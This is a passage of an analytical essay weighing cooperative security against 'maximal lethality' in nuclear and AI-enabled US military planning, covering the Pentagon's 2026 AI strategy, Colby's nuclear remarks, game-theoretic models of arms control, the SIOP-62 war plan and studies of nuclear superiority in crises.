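# International cooperation as an alternative to maximal lethality in nuclear and AI-enabled military planning

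## What the claim says and how to test it

States with nuclear weapons can protect themselves from one another in two broad ways. They can build forces that would do more damage to the enemy than the enemy could do to them, or they can agree with the enemy to limit weapons, exchange information and keep lines of communication open. The United States and the Soviet Union did both during the Cold War, often in the same year, and people still argue about which one protected them.

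Supporters of cooperation hold that rivals who accepted limits and kept talking gained more security than rivals who sought the greatest destructive advantage. Some add that artificial intelligence may widen this difference, because it leaves leaders less time to find out what an adversary is doing. Opponents reply that safety comes from being visibly able to win. They argue that an agreement gives an advantage to states that break it by restricting those that comply, and that a state that falls behind in military AI will soon have nothing to bargain with.

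Two terms will stand for these positions. *Maximal lethality* is planning whose first aim is the greatest capacity to destroy an enemy's forces or society, with restraint treated as a cost. *Cooperative security* is the reduction of threats by agreement with the rival, through limits, inspections, shared information and joint work, while deterrence stays in place. (So it is not disarmament, and a government can practise it with a large arsenal.)

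### Lethality in current American policy

The word "lethality" is prominent now because of Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense, which a presidential order renamed the Department of War in September 2025. At the signing he promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", according to Mediaite's *Pete Hegseth Promises the U.S. Military Will Now Embrace ‘Maximum Lethality’*. He used the phrase again on 30 September 2025 before hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia. Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes him attacking "stupid rules of engagement", the orders that tell troops when they may use force, and calling for "common sense, maximum lethality and authority for warfighters" instead. So he uses the phrase mostly to mean giving soldiers more freedom in conventional fighting, which has little to do with how many nuclear warheads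 the country owns.

Hegseth did give a strategic reason for it in *READ: Hegseth’s Speech to Generals and Admirals*, the transcript of his Quantico address. He said that the military's first job was to be strong "so that we can prevent war in the first place", and he called pacifism naive about human nature. This is the old argument that strength keeps the peace because an enemy who expects to lose will not attack.

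Critics dispute different parts of the claim. *What Does Lethality Really Mean in Modern War?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that Hegseth asked the right question but treats warrior spirit as only one ingredient of a force that also depends on society and complex institutions. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch objected to the aim itself, calling a sole focus on maximum lethality "inherently incompatible with civilian protection" in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. The article ties that worry to AI systems that select targets faster and in greater numbers, and gives the war in Iran as one example. Mathias Risse of Harvard quotes Hegseth as saying, four days into that war, that his rules of engagement were meant "to unleash American power, not shackle it".

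Hegseth applied the same outlook to AI. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes three coordinated memoranda that his department issued on 9 January 2026 and the speech he gave on 12 January. The central memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), sets out the programme for which Hegseth's speech and the press release used the name AI Acceleration Strategy. In it, Hegseth directs the armed forces to become "AI-first" and describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future".

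Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are meant to serve as examples. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network is meant to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Project Grant is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results", a phrase Hegseth does not explain. The other four cover simulation, turning intelligence into weapons quickly, and AI tools for the department's three million personnel and its office work.

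The working rules matter more than the projects. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast fielding, and he creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. The technology is meant to "compound the lethality of our military", and he asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how far an AI system does what the people in charge of it intend.

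The case for hurrying rests on what rivals are doing. Hegseth said at the launch that America was finished with "running a peacetime science fair while our adversaries are running a wartime arms race" (Lokmat Times, *Must ensure America's military AI dominance so no adversary can exploit*, 2026). If he is right about the adversaries, delay is dangerous, and trading some reliability for speed could be sensible. But the memorandum contains no estimate of the risk from delay or from lower reliability. It mentions rivals only as competitors to beat, not how they might respond if America speeds up.

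On 30 September 2026, back at Quantico, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones, robots and AI. The United States has eleven combatant commands, which run its forces by region or task, and it last created one in 2019, for space, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). A four-star officer will lead the new one. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon wants to triple its spending on autonomous warfare and has asked for $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology.

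The command is still a plan. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that it is about a year away and will be created through a procurement effort called Project Agincourt. The plan has grown since a congressional hearing on the 2027 budget, where Hegseth spoke only of a "sub-unified command", a lesser body inside an existing one. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that by mid-October each of the services was to set up its own component as well. The military reasoning comes from Ukraine, where cheap drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, by one estimate that The Korea Times repeats. A defence ministry would be negligent to ignore that figure, whatever one thinks of the slogan.

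### The nuclear vocabulary, and Colby's speech

None of this is American nuclear doctrine. The unclassified text of the AI memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, and the official in charge of nuclear policy talks quite differently from Hegseth.

*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with either unacceptable punishment or failure. Against a nuclear power, the threat of punishment depends on the victim's ability to retaliate after a first strike. Strategists call this ability *second-strike capability*, and several countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines to preserve it, because submarines are hard to find.

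A little arithmetic gives a sense of how hard it is to take this ability away. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker can destroy each with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the rest. On average five survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. Raise the figure to 99 per cent per weapon and the attacker still has only a 37 per cent chance of getting them all. (Independence is a generous assumption for the defender, since a single failure of command or warning could disable many weapons together.)

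*Counterforce* is the targeting of an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. *Damage limitation* is the attempt to reduce the harm a country would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch or intercepting them afterwards. A government can want both for a decent reason, which is that fewer of its citizens would die. To an adversary, however, a force that is good at limiting damage is also good at striking first. This can weaken *crisis stability*, the absence of an incentive to strike first during a crisis. If leaders on one side believe they will lose their weapons unless they fire them soon, they have an incentive to strike first, even if neither side wanted a war.

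Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, spoke on 5 August 2026 at the annual symposium of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. In *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (2026), he called nuclear modernisation the most important single initiative for the American military and said that the country must have "secure second-strike forces". He announced no change in declaratory policy, which is what a government says in public about when it would use nuclear weapons. He mainly argued that a strategy should risk no more than the interests at stake are worth, and that a president should have more options than the present forces provide.

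*DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) gives more detail on what those options might be. Colby told the audience that a review then under way would examine "rationally employable, limited options that advantage us" and that might control escalation. Liang takes this to mean more types of tactical nuclear weapon, with shorter range and smaller yield, for use on a battlefield. Colby rejected plans that amount to blowing up the world, as well as plans that assume America can simply remove the enemy's arsenal. He said of China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Liang also cites an NBC News report that the review would give less weight to damage limitation, in the strong sense of preventing an enemy from retaliating after an American first strike.

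Colby has held something like this view for years. In the *Texas National Security Review*, he called general nuclear war "tantamount to suicide" (Colby, 2018). *If You Want Peace, Prepare for Nuclear War* (Colby, 2018) argued that the United States needed the strategy and weapons to fight a limited nuclear war "and come out on top". These positions are consistent because, if total superiority is out of reach, the contest moves down to smaller uses of force, where he does want an advantage. *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (Colby, 2026) explains that this smaller contest worries him because, in a war close to Russia or China, the opponent may care more about the outcome than Americans do. In August, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026), he stressed the danger of a regional nuclear conflict more than that of a massive surprise attack.

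This approach is neither maximal lethality nor cooperative security, and people object to it from both sides. Liang quotes an unnamed congressional staffer who thinks the reported retreat from strategic superiority conflicts with the president's aims. Lyons (2026), in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, argues that a force that can retaliate massively may still not be enough to deter two nuclear peers at once. His remedy includes credible options for regional war and a capacity to expand. On the other side, opponents of a larger strategic force expect Russia and China to expand their own forces in response. Small weapons carry a separate risk, because the enemy may not recognise a limited strike as limited. Admiral Richard Correll, who leads Strategic Command, says that more tactical launchers would make an adversary slower to consider nuclear use. He and Colby left open whether the United States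 would use such weapons first or only in response.

Defense Daily's *Colby: Arms Control Must Evolve Beyond Treaties, But Talks With China Still ‘Realistic’* reports that Colby also said at the same event that the United States must pursue arms control while keeping a credible deterrent. But Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes his line on limited options as one of several signs that nuclear powers are putting their effort into deterrence rather than cooperation. Other signs it lists include the American Golden Dome missile defence plan and France's decision to enlarge its arsenal.

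### Why rivals might cooperate at all

In his 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of how defensive preparations backfire. In a *security dilemma*, one state, afraid of another, buys weapons that it means to use only in defence. The other state can't tell that the weapons are only for defence, so it buys weapons too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. Both have spent money and are less safe.

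Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended on whether attack is easier than defence and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Where attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, even peaceful states have reason to fear each other. Where defence has the advantage and the weapons are easy to tell apart, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. Secure second-strike forces come close to this second condition, since a submarine that can punish an attacker but can't disarm one doesn't reduce the other side's security.

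Autonomous weapons seem harder to classify as offensive or defensive. A drone swarm that guards a coast today might be able to cross a strait after a software update, which satellite images would not show. Hegseth's remark about the science fair roughly expresses how the dilemma looks to someone caught in it. A Chinese planner reading the announcement of the new American command could draw the same conclusion about China's own pace.

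Jervis's spiral applies only to states that would both be content to leave each other alone, and advocates of superior force stop accepting the account where that condition fails. If one state wants conquest, arming against it is correct, and restraint gives it an opening. Much of the disagreement over particular cases is about which kind of rival a state faced.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin treat arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. It doesn't always require fewer weapons, since a change that makes each side's forces harder to destroy can reduce the pressure to fire first. The first two aims can conflict, because a war that looks less destructive may look more acceptable. This is a common criticism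 of small nuclear weapons.

A commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme went further in its 1982 report, *Common Security*. It argued that in the nuclear age neither side could gain security at the other's expense, so they would have to seek it together. Ten years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Ashton Carter, William Perry and John Steinbruner published *A New Concept of Cooperative Security*. They wanted states to organise their forces to defend their own territory, to be open about them, and to make the means of a large attack hard to assemble. Carter and Perry both later ran the Pentagon, so the idea has had support from insiders too. It is unclear whether it suits the present. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can be extended to three nuclear peers with unresolved political disputes, though it is looking for other forms of cooperation.

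### Two small games

A numerical version of the *prisoner's dilemma* makes the disagreement clearer. Two rival states, A and B, each choose between restraint and arming. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the game is played only once, arming is better for A whatever B does, because A gets 5 instead of 3 if B doesn't arm, and 1 instead of 0 if B does. The same is true for B, so both arm and get 1, though both would have gotten 3 if neither had armed.

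Repetition changes that. Suppose each side restrains itself until the other arms, and from then on arms for ever. Let w be the weight that a government puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. Lasting restraint is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). Cheating brings 5 once and then 1 every year, which adds up to 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiply both by (1 − w), and restraint is at least as good when

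3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which means w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A government that values next year at least half as much as this one has no reason to cheat if its rival follows the same rule.

The calculation assumes that the victim notices every violation at once. If the victim instead catches a cheater in any given year with probability p, and an uncaught cheater goes on collecting 5, the condition becomes w ≥ 1/(1 + p). The threshold is 0.5 when detection is certain, 0.67 when the chance is one in two, and 0.91 when it is one in ten. Most governments have not shown as much patience as that last figure requires. Whether cooperation is worthwhile therefore depends partly on *verification*, the means by which each party checks that the other keeps an agreement. Rivals find it hard to agree on verification, partly because an inspector who can catch cheating may also identify targets for an attack.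 False alarms can also end cooperation. If retaliation is permanent and there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, cooperation lasts twenty years on average before it collapses, even if nobody cheats.

The model also applies only if there is a next round. A successful disarming strike would end the game, and no later punishment could make up for it. Second-strike capability is therefore part of what makes restraint possible between nuclear rivals, so governments do not have to choose between deterrence and cooperation.

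The *assurance game* describes rivals who would both honestly prefer restraint but aren't sure of each other.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A side that trusts the other to hold back no longer gains by cheating, because restraint is then worth 4 and arming only 3. The only remaining reason to arm is fear that the other side will. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 4q to A and arming is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Restraint is at least as good as arming when 4q ≥ q + 2, that is, when q is at least 2/3.

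This game has one round, so catching a cheater afterwards achieves nothing. Information helps only if it arrives before a state chooses, when it can raise q, or early enough to reduce the loss from betrayal. If good monitoring gives a betrayed state time to rearm, so that it ends up with 1 instead of 0, the trust it needs to cooperate drops from 2/3 to 1/2. *Confidence-building measures* work this way. They are usually voluntary steps, such as hotlines or advance notice of missile tests, that make military activity easier to interpret without limiting it.

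The same table also supports a good argument for the other camp. If the 0 for being exploited is changed to −10, to represent conquest or a disarming attack, the required trust rises to 12/13, about 92 per cent. A planner who thinks that way can sincerely want peace and still refuse to hold back. Neither table includes an outcome for winning the race outright. Believers in superiority think one side can sometimes get so far ahead that the other gives up, in which case both sets of numbers are wrong. The games show what someone has to believe about detection, patience and the consequences of being wrong to prefer one policy to the other, but they can't settle which numbers describe a real rivalry.

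### What would count as evidence

The record since 1960 provides some evidence for testing those beliefs. Five cases concern nuclear policy: the American war plan of 1960, the Cuban missile crisis, the missile treaties that began in 1972, the reciprocal cuts of 1991, and the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Four concern AI: its possible effect on the value of superior force, a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship in 2026, simulated crises with language models, and the agreements on AI and nuclear weapons since 2024. The useful questions for each case are what force and cooperation each offered, what happened, and how someone on the other side of the debate would interpret the result.

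The first test of cooperation is whether the threat fell. It falls if fewer weapons can reach their targets, leaders have more time to decide, or a country would need longer to build its first bomb. Signatures and declarations don't count. The second test is whether the result lasted. An arrangement that survives a change of government or a serious quarrel is worth more than one that ends when the political mood changes, though even ten years of reduced danger have value.

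The test should also compare what the policy cost and risked with an alternative that was actually available. Comparing a flawed treaty with perfect inspection, or a military build-up with surrender, is useless. Risk should be assessed separately because a dangerous policy can turn out well. A posture with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year would still have about a two-in-three chance of avoiding one for forty years (0.99 to the power of 40 is 0.67). Survival is therefore weak evidence that a policy was safe, and the assessment should include near misses.

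The record may make cooperation look more effective than it is, because governments may sign agreements only when agreeing is easy. If there are twenty rivalries, eight mild and twelve bitter, and only the mild pairs sign treaties, the signatories will fight less often even if the treaties do nothing. A careless observer will then credit the treaties. Checking what each side gave up that it wanted to keep is a partial safeguard. The destruction of working weapons is much better evidence that cooperation worked than a limit on a weapon nobody planned to build.

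The other mistake is to credit agreements with a peace that may have been due to deterrence. Washington and Moscow kept thousands of warheads pointed at each other while they negotiated. The useful comparisons are those in which deterrence stayed about the same while an agreement took effect or lapsed. If inspections stop and each side begins to assume the worst about the other, even though both arsenals remain in place, the inspections were probably helping. Claims for superior force need the same test, because a rival who backed down before a larger arsenal might also have backed down before a smaller one that could survive a first strike.

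## The American war plan of 1960 and the case for nuclear superiority

In December 1960, weeks before Dwight Eisenhower left the presidency, the Pentagon approved its first comprehensive plan for nuclear war. The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, combined the nuclear weapons of the Air Force, Navy and Army in one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. It is the clearest historical case of planning for maximal lethality, because the planners wanted near-certain destruction of every target on their list and treated exceptions as a threat to the plan.

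Historians can follow the planning closely because the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has spent decades getting the papers declassified. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) contains many of them, with a commentary. The transcript of President Kennedy's September 1961 briefing also survives, as *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961).

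The plan solved a coordination problem. By 1960 commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific had nuclear weapons, as did the Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC), and they often wanted to hit the same targets. Without a common timetable, American crews might have flown into each other's explosions.

### How the planners arrived at more than 3,000 weapons

The planners started with a list of over 80,000 potential targets, called the Bombing Encyclopedia, and cut it to 3,729 installations they considered essential to attack. Since one weapon could destroy several neighbouring installations, 1,060 aim points covered them all. Roughly 800 of the aim points were military, and the rest were mostly cities and industry.

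This mixture came from a secret study that Eisenhower ordered in 1959. The study compared an attack on military targets, an attack on cities and industry, and an "optimum mix" of both, and concluded that only the mix would allow the United States to "prevail". George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, wrote in his diary that prevailing in this study meant killing more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. Eisenhower approved the concept in February 1960.

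The next decision was how sure the planners had to be of destroying each target. Censors removed parts of the guidance, but Burr reconstructs it as requiring a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to nuclear forces and a 90 per cent chance of destroying half the floor space in industrial areas. Missiles could fail and air defences could shoot down bombers, so the planners assigned several weapons to one aim point.

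If each weapon arrives with probability p, the chance that at least one of n weapons arrives is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A progress report from October 1960 put p at 74.5 per cent for the forces on alert, so the chance is 93.5 per cent with two weapons and 98.3 per cent with three. At one stage the planners wanted 97 per cent for 202 aim points, which takes three weapons each. On average 2.2 of the three would get through, and an aim point assigned three weapons to make one explosion nearly certain would usually be hit by at least two.

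The size of the arsenal depended heavily on the level of assurance chosen. By the same formula, the number of weapons needed for a given assurance A is ln(1 − A)/ln(1 − p), so raising A from 90 to 99 per cent doubles the number, and lowering it to 70 per cent cuts the number almost in half. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, gave these same proportions to the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, in February 1961.

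The planners also left out fire and radiation when they calculated damage, counting only blast, and they counted a bomb that missed its target as zero. When McNamara asked how many weapons they would use on a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had destroyed with one 22-kiloton bomb, the answer was three of 80 kilotons each, or about eleven times the explosive power.

The totals depended on how long American forces had to prepare. Only the alert force could launch with little warning, but the entire force could launch if it had at least fourteen hours.

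| | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and missiles | 1,004 | 2,244 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1,685 | 3,267 |
| Aim points | 725 | 1,060 |
| Explosive yield (megatons) | 2,164 | 7,847 |
| Estimated deaths (millions) | 175 | 285 |

The counts of aircraft, missiles and weapons come from Kennedy's briefing, and the alert force's aim points come from an April 1961 cable. Burr takes the figures for the full yield and the deaths from *The Wizards of Armageddon*, a 1983 book by Fred Kaplan, who saw Navy papers before the Navy closed them again. The full yield equals that of about half a million Hiroshima bombs.

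The Joint Chiefs of Staff produced lower estimates in June 1961, when the White House wanted to know what a war over Berlin would involve. *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the Archive's blog Unredacted, gives the estimated deaths as 54 per cent of the Soviet population, 104 million Chinese and 2.6 million Poles, who lived near Soviet air defences. (The Soviet figures are inconsistent, since 54 per cent of 217 million is 117 million and the Chiefs wrote 108 million.) All of these estimates are probably too low, because the planners gave so little weight to fire.

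The most important figure in that report is 42 per cent, the share of the Soviet Union's long-range attack forces that the Joint Chiefs expected to severely damage if the United States struck first. So the plan could kill half the Soviet population and still leave a force that could devastate American cities. In September, Kennedy's briefer told him that some Soviet weapons would reach the United States under any circumstances.

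### China, and the case for a rigid plan

SIOP-62 put China on the same target list as the Soviet Union and called for striking both, whether or not China had joined the war. Its fourteen options differed in how many hours the forces had to prepare and hardly at all in whom they would attack. The planners had provided for sparing most targets in Eastern Europe but had made no such provision for China.

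General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, noticed this on a chart that showed tens of millions of Chinese deaths. According to Kaplan, whose account rests on interviews, Shoup asked what would happen if China wasn't fighting. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC and directed the planning, said he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that a plan that killed millions of Chinese "when it isn't even their war" was not a good plan. He later argued in writing that the war plan, unlike national policy, did not distinguish between the communist countries.

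Power and the other officers who defended the plan had reasons for it. The first weapons to arrive were supposed to destroy air defences and open corridors for the bombers behind them, so removing one group of targets could expose the crews sent against another. Bombers held back for later might not survive on the ground. After a Soviet attack, the surviving commanders would have broken communications and very little time, and nobody had a way to rework the plan quickly. The briefing to Kennedy cited "an overriding requirement for simplicity" and argued that sparing cities wouldn't achieve much, since so many military targets were close to them and fallout would kill millions anyway.

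Phil Walton, a retired Air Force missile officer, argued in a comment under the Unredacted post that assigning several weapons to a target was ordinary prudence because well under half of the early missiles were ready to launch at any time. He wrote that people who called this "overkill" didn't understand the planning. He is right that the missiles were unreliable, and this explains assigning two or three weapons to a missile base. It doesn't explain a damage standard that ignored fire, or bombing a country that might have stayed out of the war.

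### Objections from inside the government

Kistiakowsky visited SAC's headquarters in November 1960 with a letter from Eisenhower that more or less forced the planners to cooperate. He reported that their methods produced overkill and "unjustified additional force requirements". The planners used the same target list for a first strike and for retaliation, so a retaliatory attack might put five weapons on a base the Soviet bombers had already left. He still advised Eisenhower to put the plan into effect, as the best available under the circumstances.

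The Navy objected more strongly. Admiral Arleigh Burke, its chief, pointed out that the bombs counted as misses would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". He wanted a study of worldwide contamination, and he thought striking first would not prevent serious damage to the United States. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, warned that fallout from so many weapons could harm Americans as well as their enemies. The Army's chief of staff, George Decker, complained that the planners had found targets for the weapons they had, when they should have first decided what the attack was for.

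Some of this criticism came from the Navy's rivalry with the Air Force. The Navy was about to deploy Polaris, a submarine-launched missile that could survive a first strike but was too inaccurate to hit hardened military targets, so a smaller plan aimed at cities would have suited it. Burke also believed the Air Force was trying to take over all nuclear forces, and he compared its methods to those of the Communists. But Kistiakowsky, who had no stake in that rivalry, reached much the same conclusions.

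Eisenhower told his naval aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". He now wanted to cut it down to what deterrence required. But he had approved the mix of targets himself and insisted on a single simultaneous attack, and he had only weeks left in office.

Kennedy is often quoted as saying, "And we call ourselves the human race", after he heard the war plan. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* suggests that he may have said it after a different briefing, by a committee that estimated each year what a nuclear war would do to both countries. It is better documented that he wanted choices. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, one of his aides, the economist Carl Kaysen, criticised SIOP-62 and outlined a smaller first strike against Soviet nuclear forces. The president's military adviser, Maxwell Taylor, sent Kennedy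 a memorandum on it in September. Kaysen's paper is awkward for both sides of the debate because his plan was much more humane than the official one, and for that reason easier to imagine a president using.

The next version, SIOP-63, offered more options, including one for military targets only, but Burr quotes an insider who called them "five choices for massive retaliation". The plan's basic structure lasted until the late 1970s.

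No treaty was on offer when the United States drew up SIOP-62, so it would be unfair to compare the plan with one. Moscow had rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal to let each side photograph the other from the air, and a summit in Paris had collapsed in May 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. Both governments had informally paused nuclear testing, but the Soviet Union resumed it in September 1961. The realistic alternative was a smaller force that could survive an attack, roughly what Burke wanted. This would have been a restrained form of deterrence that didn't need Soviet consent.

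### McNamara's retreat from counterforce

McNamara first tried to make the war plan more discriminating. In a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962, he said that in a nuclear war the main American objective should be to destroy the enemy's military forces, not its civilian population. He hoped this would give the Soviet Union a reason to spare American cities.

This counterforce policy was hard to limit, and it produced a fairly pure example of the security dilemma. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) describes how Washington kept finding more Soviet nuclear installations, which lengthened the target list and so raised the number of warheads the Pentagon said it needed. Soviet leaders meanwhile feared an American first strike, although striking first was never part of their own doctrine.

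By 1965 McNamara had the standard he needed to refuse Air Force requests, which he called *assured destruction*. It meant the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker as a functioning society. He set the required level of destruction at a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of its industry, and later lowered it to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half the industry.

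These fractions follow a curve of diminishing returns, in which warheads beyond the first few hundred add much less damage. Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's office of systems analysis, published the calculation with Wayne Smith in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). In their figures, 400 one-megaton warheads that reached the Soviet Union would kill 74 million people and destroy 76 per cent of its industry. Another 400 would kill 22 million more people and raise the industrial damage to 77 per cent.

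Assured destruction is a gruesome way to set a budget, and the actual war plan was still brutal. Most American weapons stayed aimed at military targets, and the plan under review in 1964 still included an option to destroy the Soviet Union and China as "viable" societies. But assured destruction did provide a limit on the buildup. McNamara held the force of land-based Minuteman missiles at 1,000, well below what the Air Force had asked for.

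He did consider damage limitation. In February 1965 he gave Congress estimates of how many of 210 million Americans an all-out war in 1970 would kill if the United States spent more on defences, shelters and weapons to destroy Soviet forces.

| Extra spending | Deaths if the Soviet Union attacks cities at once | Deaths if it attacks cities later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 million | 122 million |
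| $5 billion | 120 million | 90 million |
| $15 billion | 96 million | 59 million |
| $25 billion | 78 million | 41 million |

Taken alone, the table would be a powerful argument for spending the money. In the first column, $25 billion, which was about half the annual defence budget, saves 71 million lives. The return falls from nearly 6 million lives per billion for the first $5 billion to 1.8 million per billion for the last $10 billion, but even that last portion would be well worth spending.

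But the table holds the Soviet force fixed. McNamara answered that the Soviet Union could add missiles more cheaply than the United States could add protection. He estimated that the United States would have to spend roughly four dollars for every dollar the Soviet Union spent on offensive forces to limit deaths to about 40 million in a large first strike on cities. If Moscow was willing to pay its share, most of the benefit would disappear, and both countries would have more weapons.

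Supporters of superiority can fairly reply that the Soviet Union didn't behave like the reactive opponent in this calculation. The United States stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967. The Soviet Union caught up within a few years and kept building. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, complained in 1979 that the Soviets built whether America built or cut. So McNamara was probably right that the United States couldn't have made itself safe by racing, but wrong if he thought the Soviet Union would stop just because the United States did. An agreed limit might get both sides to stop.

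### Do states with more nuclear weapons win crises?

A government might want nuclear superiority even if it could never win a nuclear war, because superiority might make the other side give in first in confrontations short of war. Supporters of superiority can point to Berlin in 1961, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev didn't carry out his threats against the Western position, and to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The United States had far more nuclear weapons on both occasions, but it also had other advantages, so these two cases don't establish much.

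Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, offered both a theory and a statistical test. The theory treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. Suppose a state gains V if its rival gives in, loses C if the crisis ends in nuclear war, and gets nothing if it backs down itself. It should hold out as long as the risk of war, r, satisfies

(1 − r)V ≥ rC, which means r ≤ V/(V + C).

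Suppose the stakes are worth 1 to both sides. If the stronger state would lose 10 in a war and the weaker state would lose 20, the stronger one can accept a 9.1 per cent risk of war and the weaker one only 4.8 per cent. The weaker state should therefore back down first, although war would be a disaster for both.

In the same example, the weaker state outlasts the stronger one if it cares three times as much about the outcome, because its limit rises to 3/23, or 13 per cent. Kroenig doesn't deny that stakes matter, but he claims that superiority gives a state more resolve than it would otherwise have.

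For the test, Kroenig took 26 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises up to 2001 and recorded each from both sides, giving 52 observations. He classed the state with the larger arsenal as superior and counted only a win as success, so a compromise or stalemate was a failure. Superior states succeeded in 54 per cent of cases and inferior states in 15 per cent. The relationship remained after he adjusted for conventional military strength, second-strike capability and the stakes. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, the statistical chapter of his 2018 book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, reports that superior states are "over ten times more likely" to achieve their basic goals. That ratio presumably reflects the adjustments, since the raw percentages differ by less than four to one.

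In the same issue of *International Organization*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* presented evidence to the contrary. They studied about 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force. Nuclear states got their way about a fifth of the time and non-nuclear states about a third of the time. After allowing for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that neither having nuclear weapons nor having more of them than the target clearly improved a state's chances of success.

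Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to this job. A state can't use them to seize a disputed island in usable condition, and carrying out the threat would harm that state so much that the target has reason to doubt it. Their 2017 book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, adds a study of territorial disputes and histories of crises in which leaders tried nuclear brinkmanship. They accept that nuclear weapons can deter attacks but doubt that the weapons help a state take things from others.

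### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Kroenig looked at confrontations between two nuclear powers, whether or not anyone made an explicit demand, and a state that kept what it had could count as a winner. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at demands, most of them against countries without nuclear weapons, and counted a success only when the target gave way without a serious fight. Both results can be true, since a larger arsenal could help a state hold its position against a nuclear rival but be nearly useless for extracting concessions.

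The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 shows how much depends on these choices. China held military exercises opposite Taiwan, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier. Kroenig counts this as an American victory because, in his view, Washington deterred an invasion. But if China never meant to invade and mainly wanted to discourage Taiwan from declaring independence, both sides got something they wanted.

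Another problem affects Sechser and Fuhrmann more. A state that is obviously stronger may get what it wants before it has to threaten anyone. Those successes never appear in a list of threats, so the list contains a disproportionate share of hard cases. They tried to allow for this, but no statistical correction can fully account for threats that nobody made.

*Survivability not Superiority*, a draft paper from Harvard by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), re-analysed Kroenig's data. In each crisis one side's victory rules out the other's, so his 52 observations contain at most 26 independent pieces of information. Kroenig had tried to correct for this, but a mistake in a variable grouped the data into 17 clusters instead of 26. Fixing the mistake made the margin of error about 43 per cent larger. With a further adjustment for small samples, the p-value (the chance of seeing so strong a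 pattern if superiority made no difference) rose from 0.003 to 0.072, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

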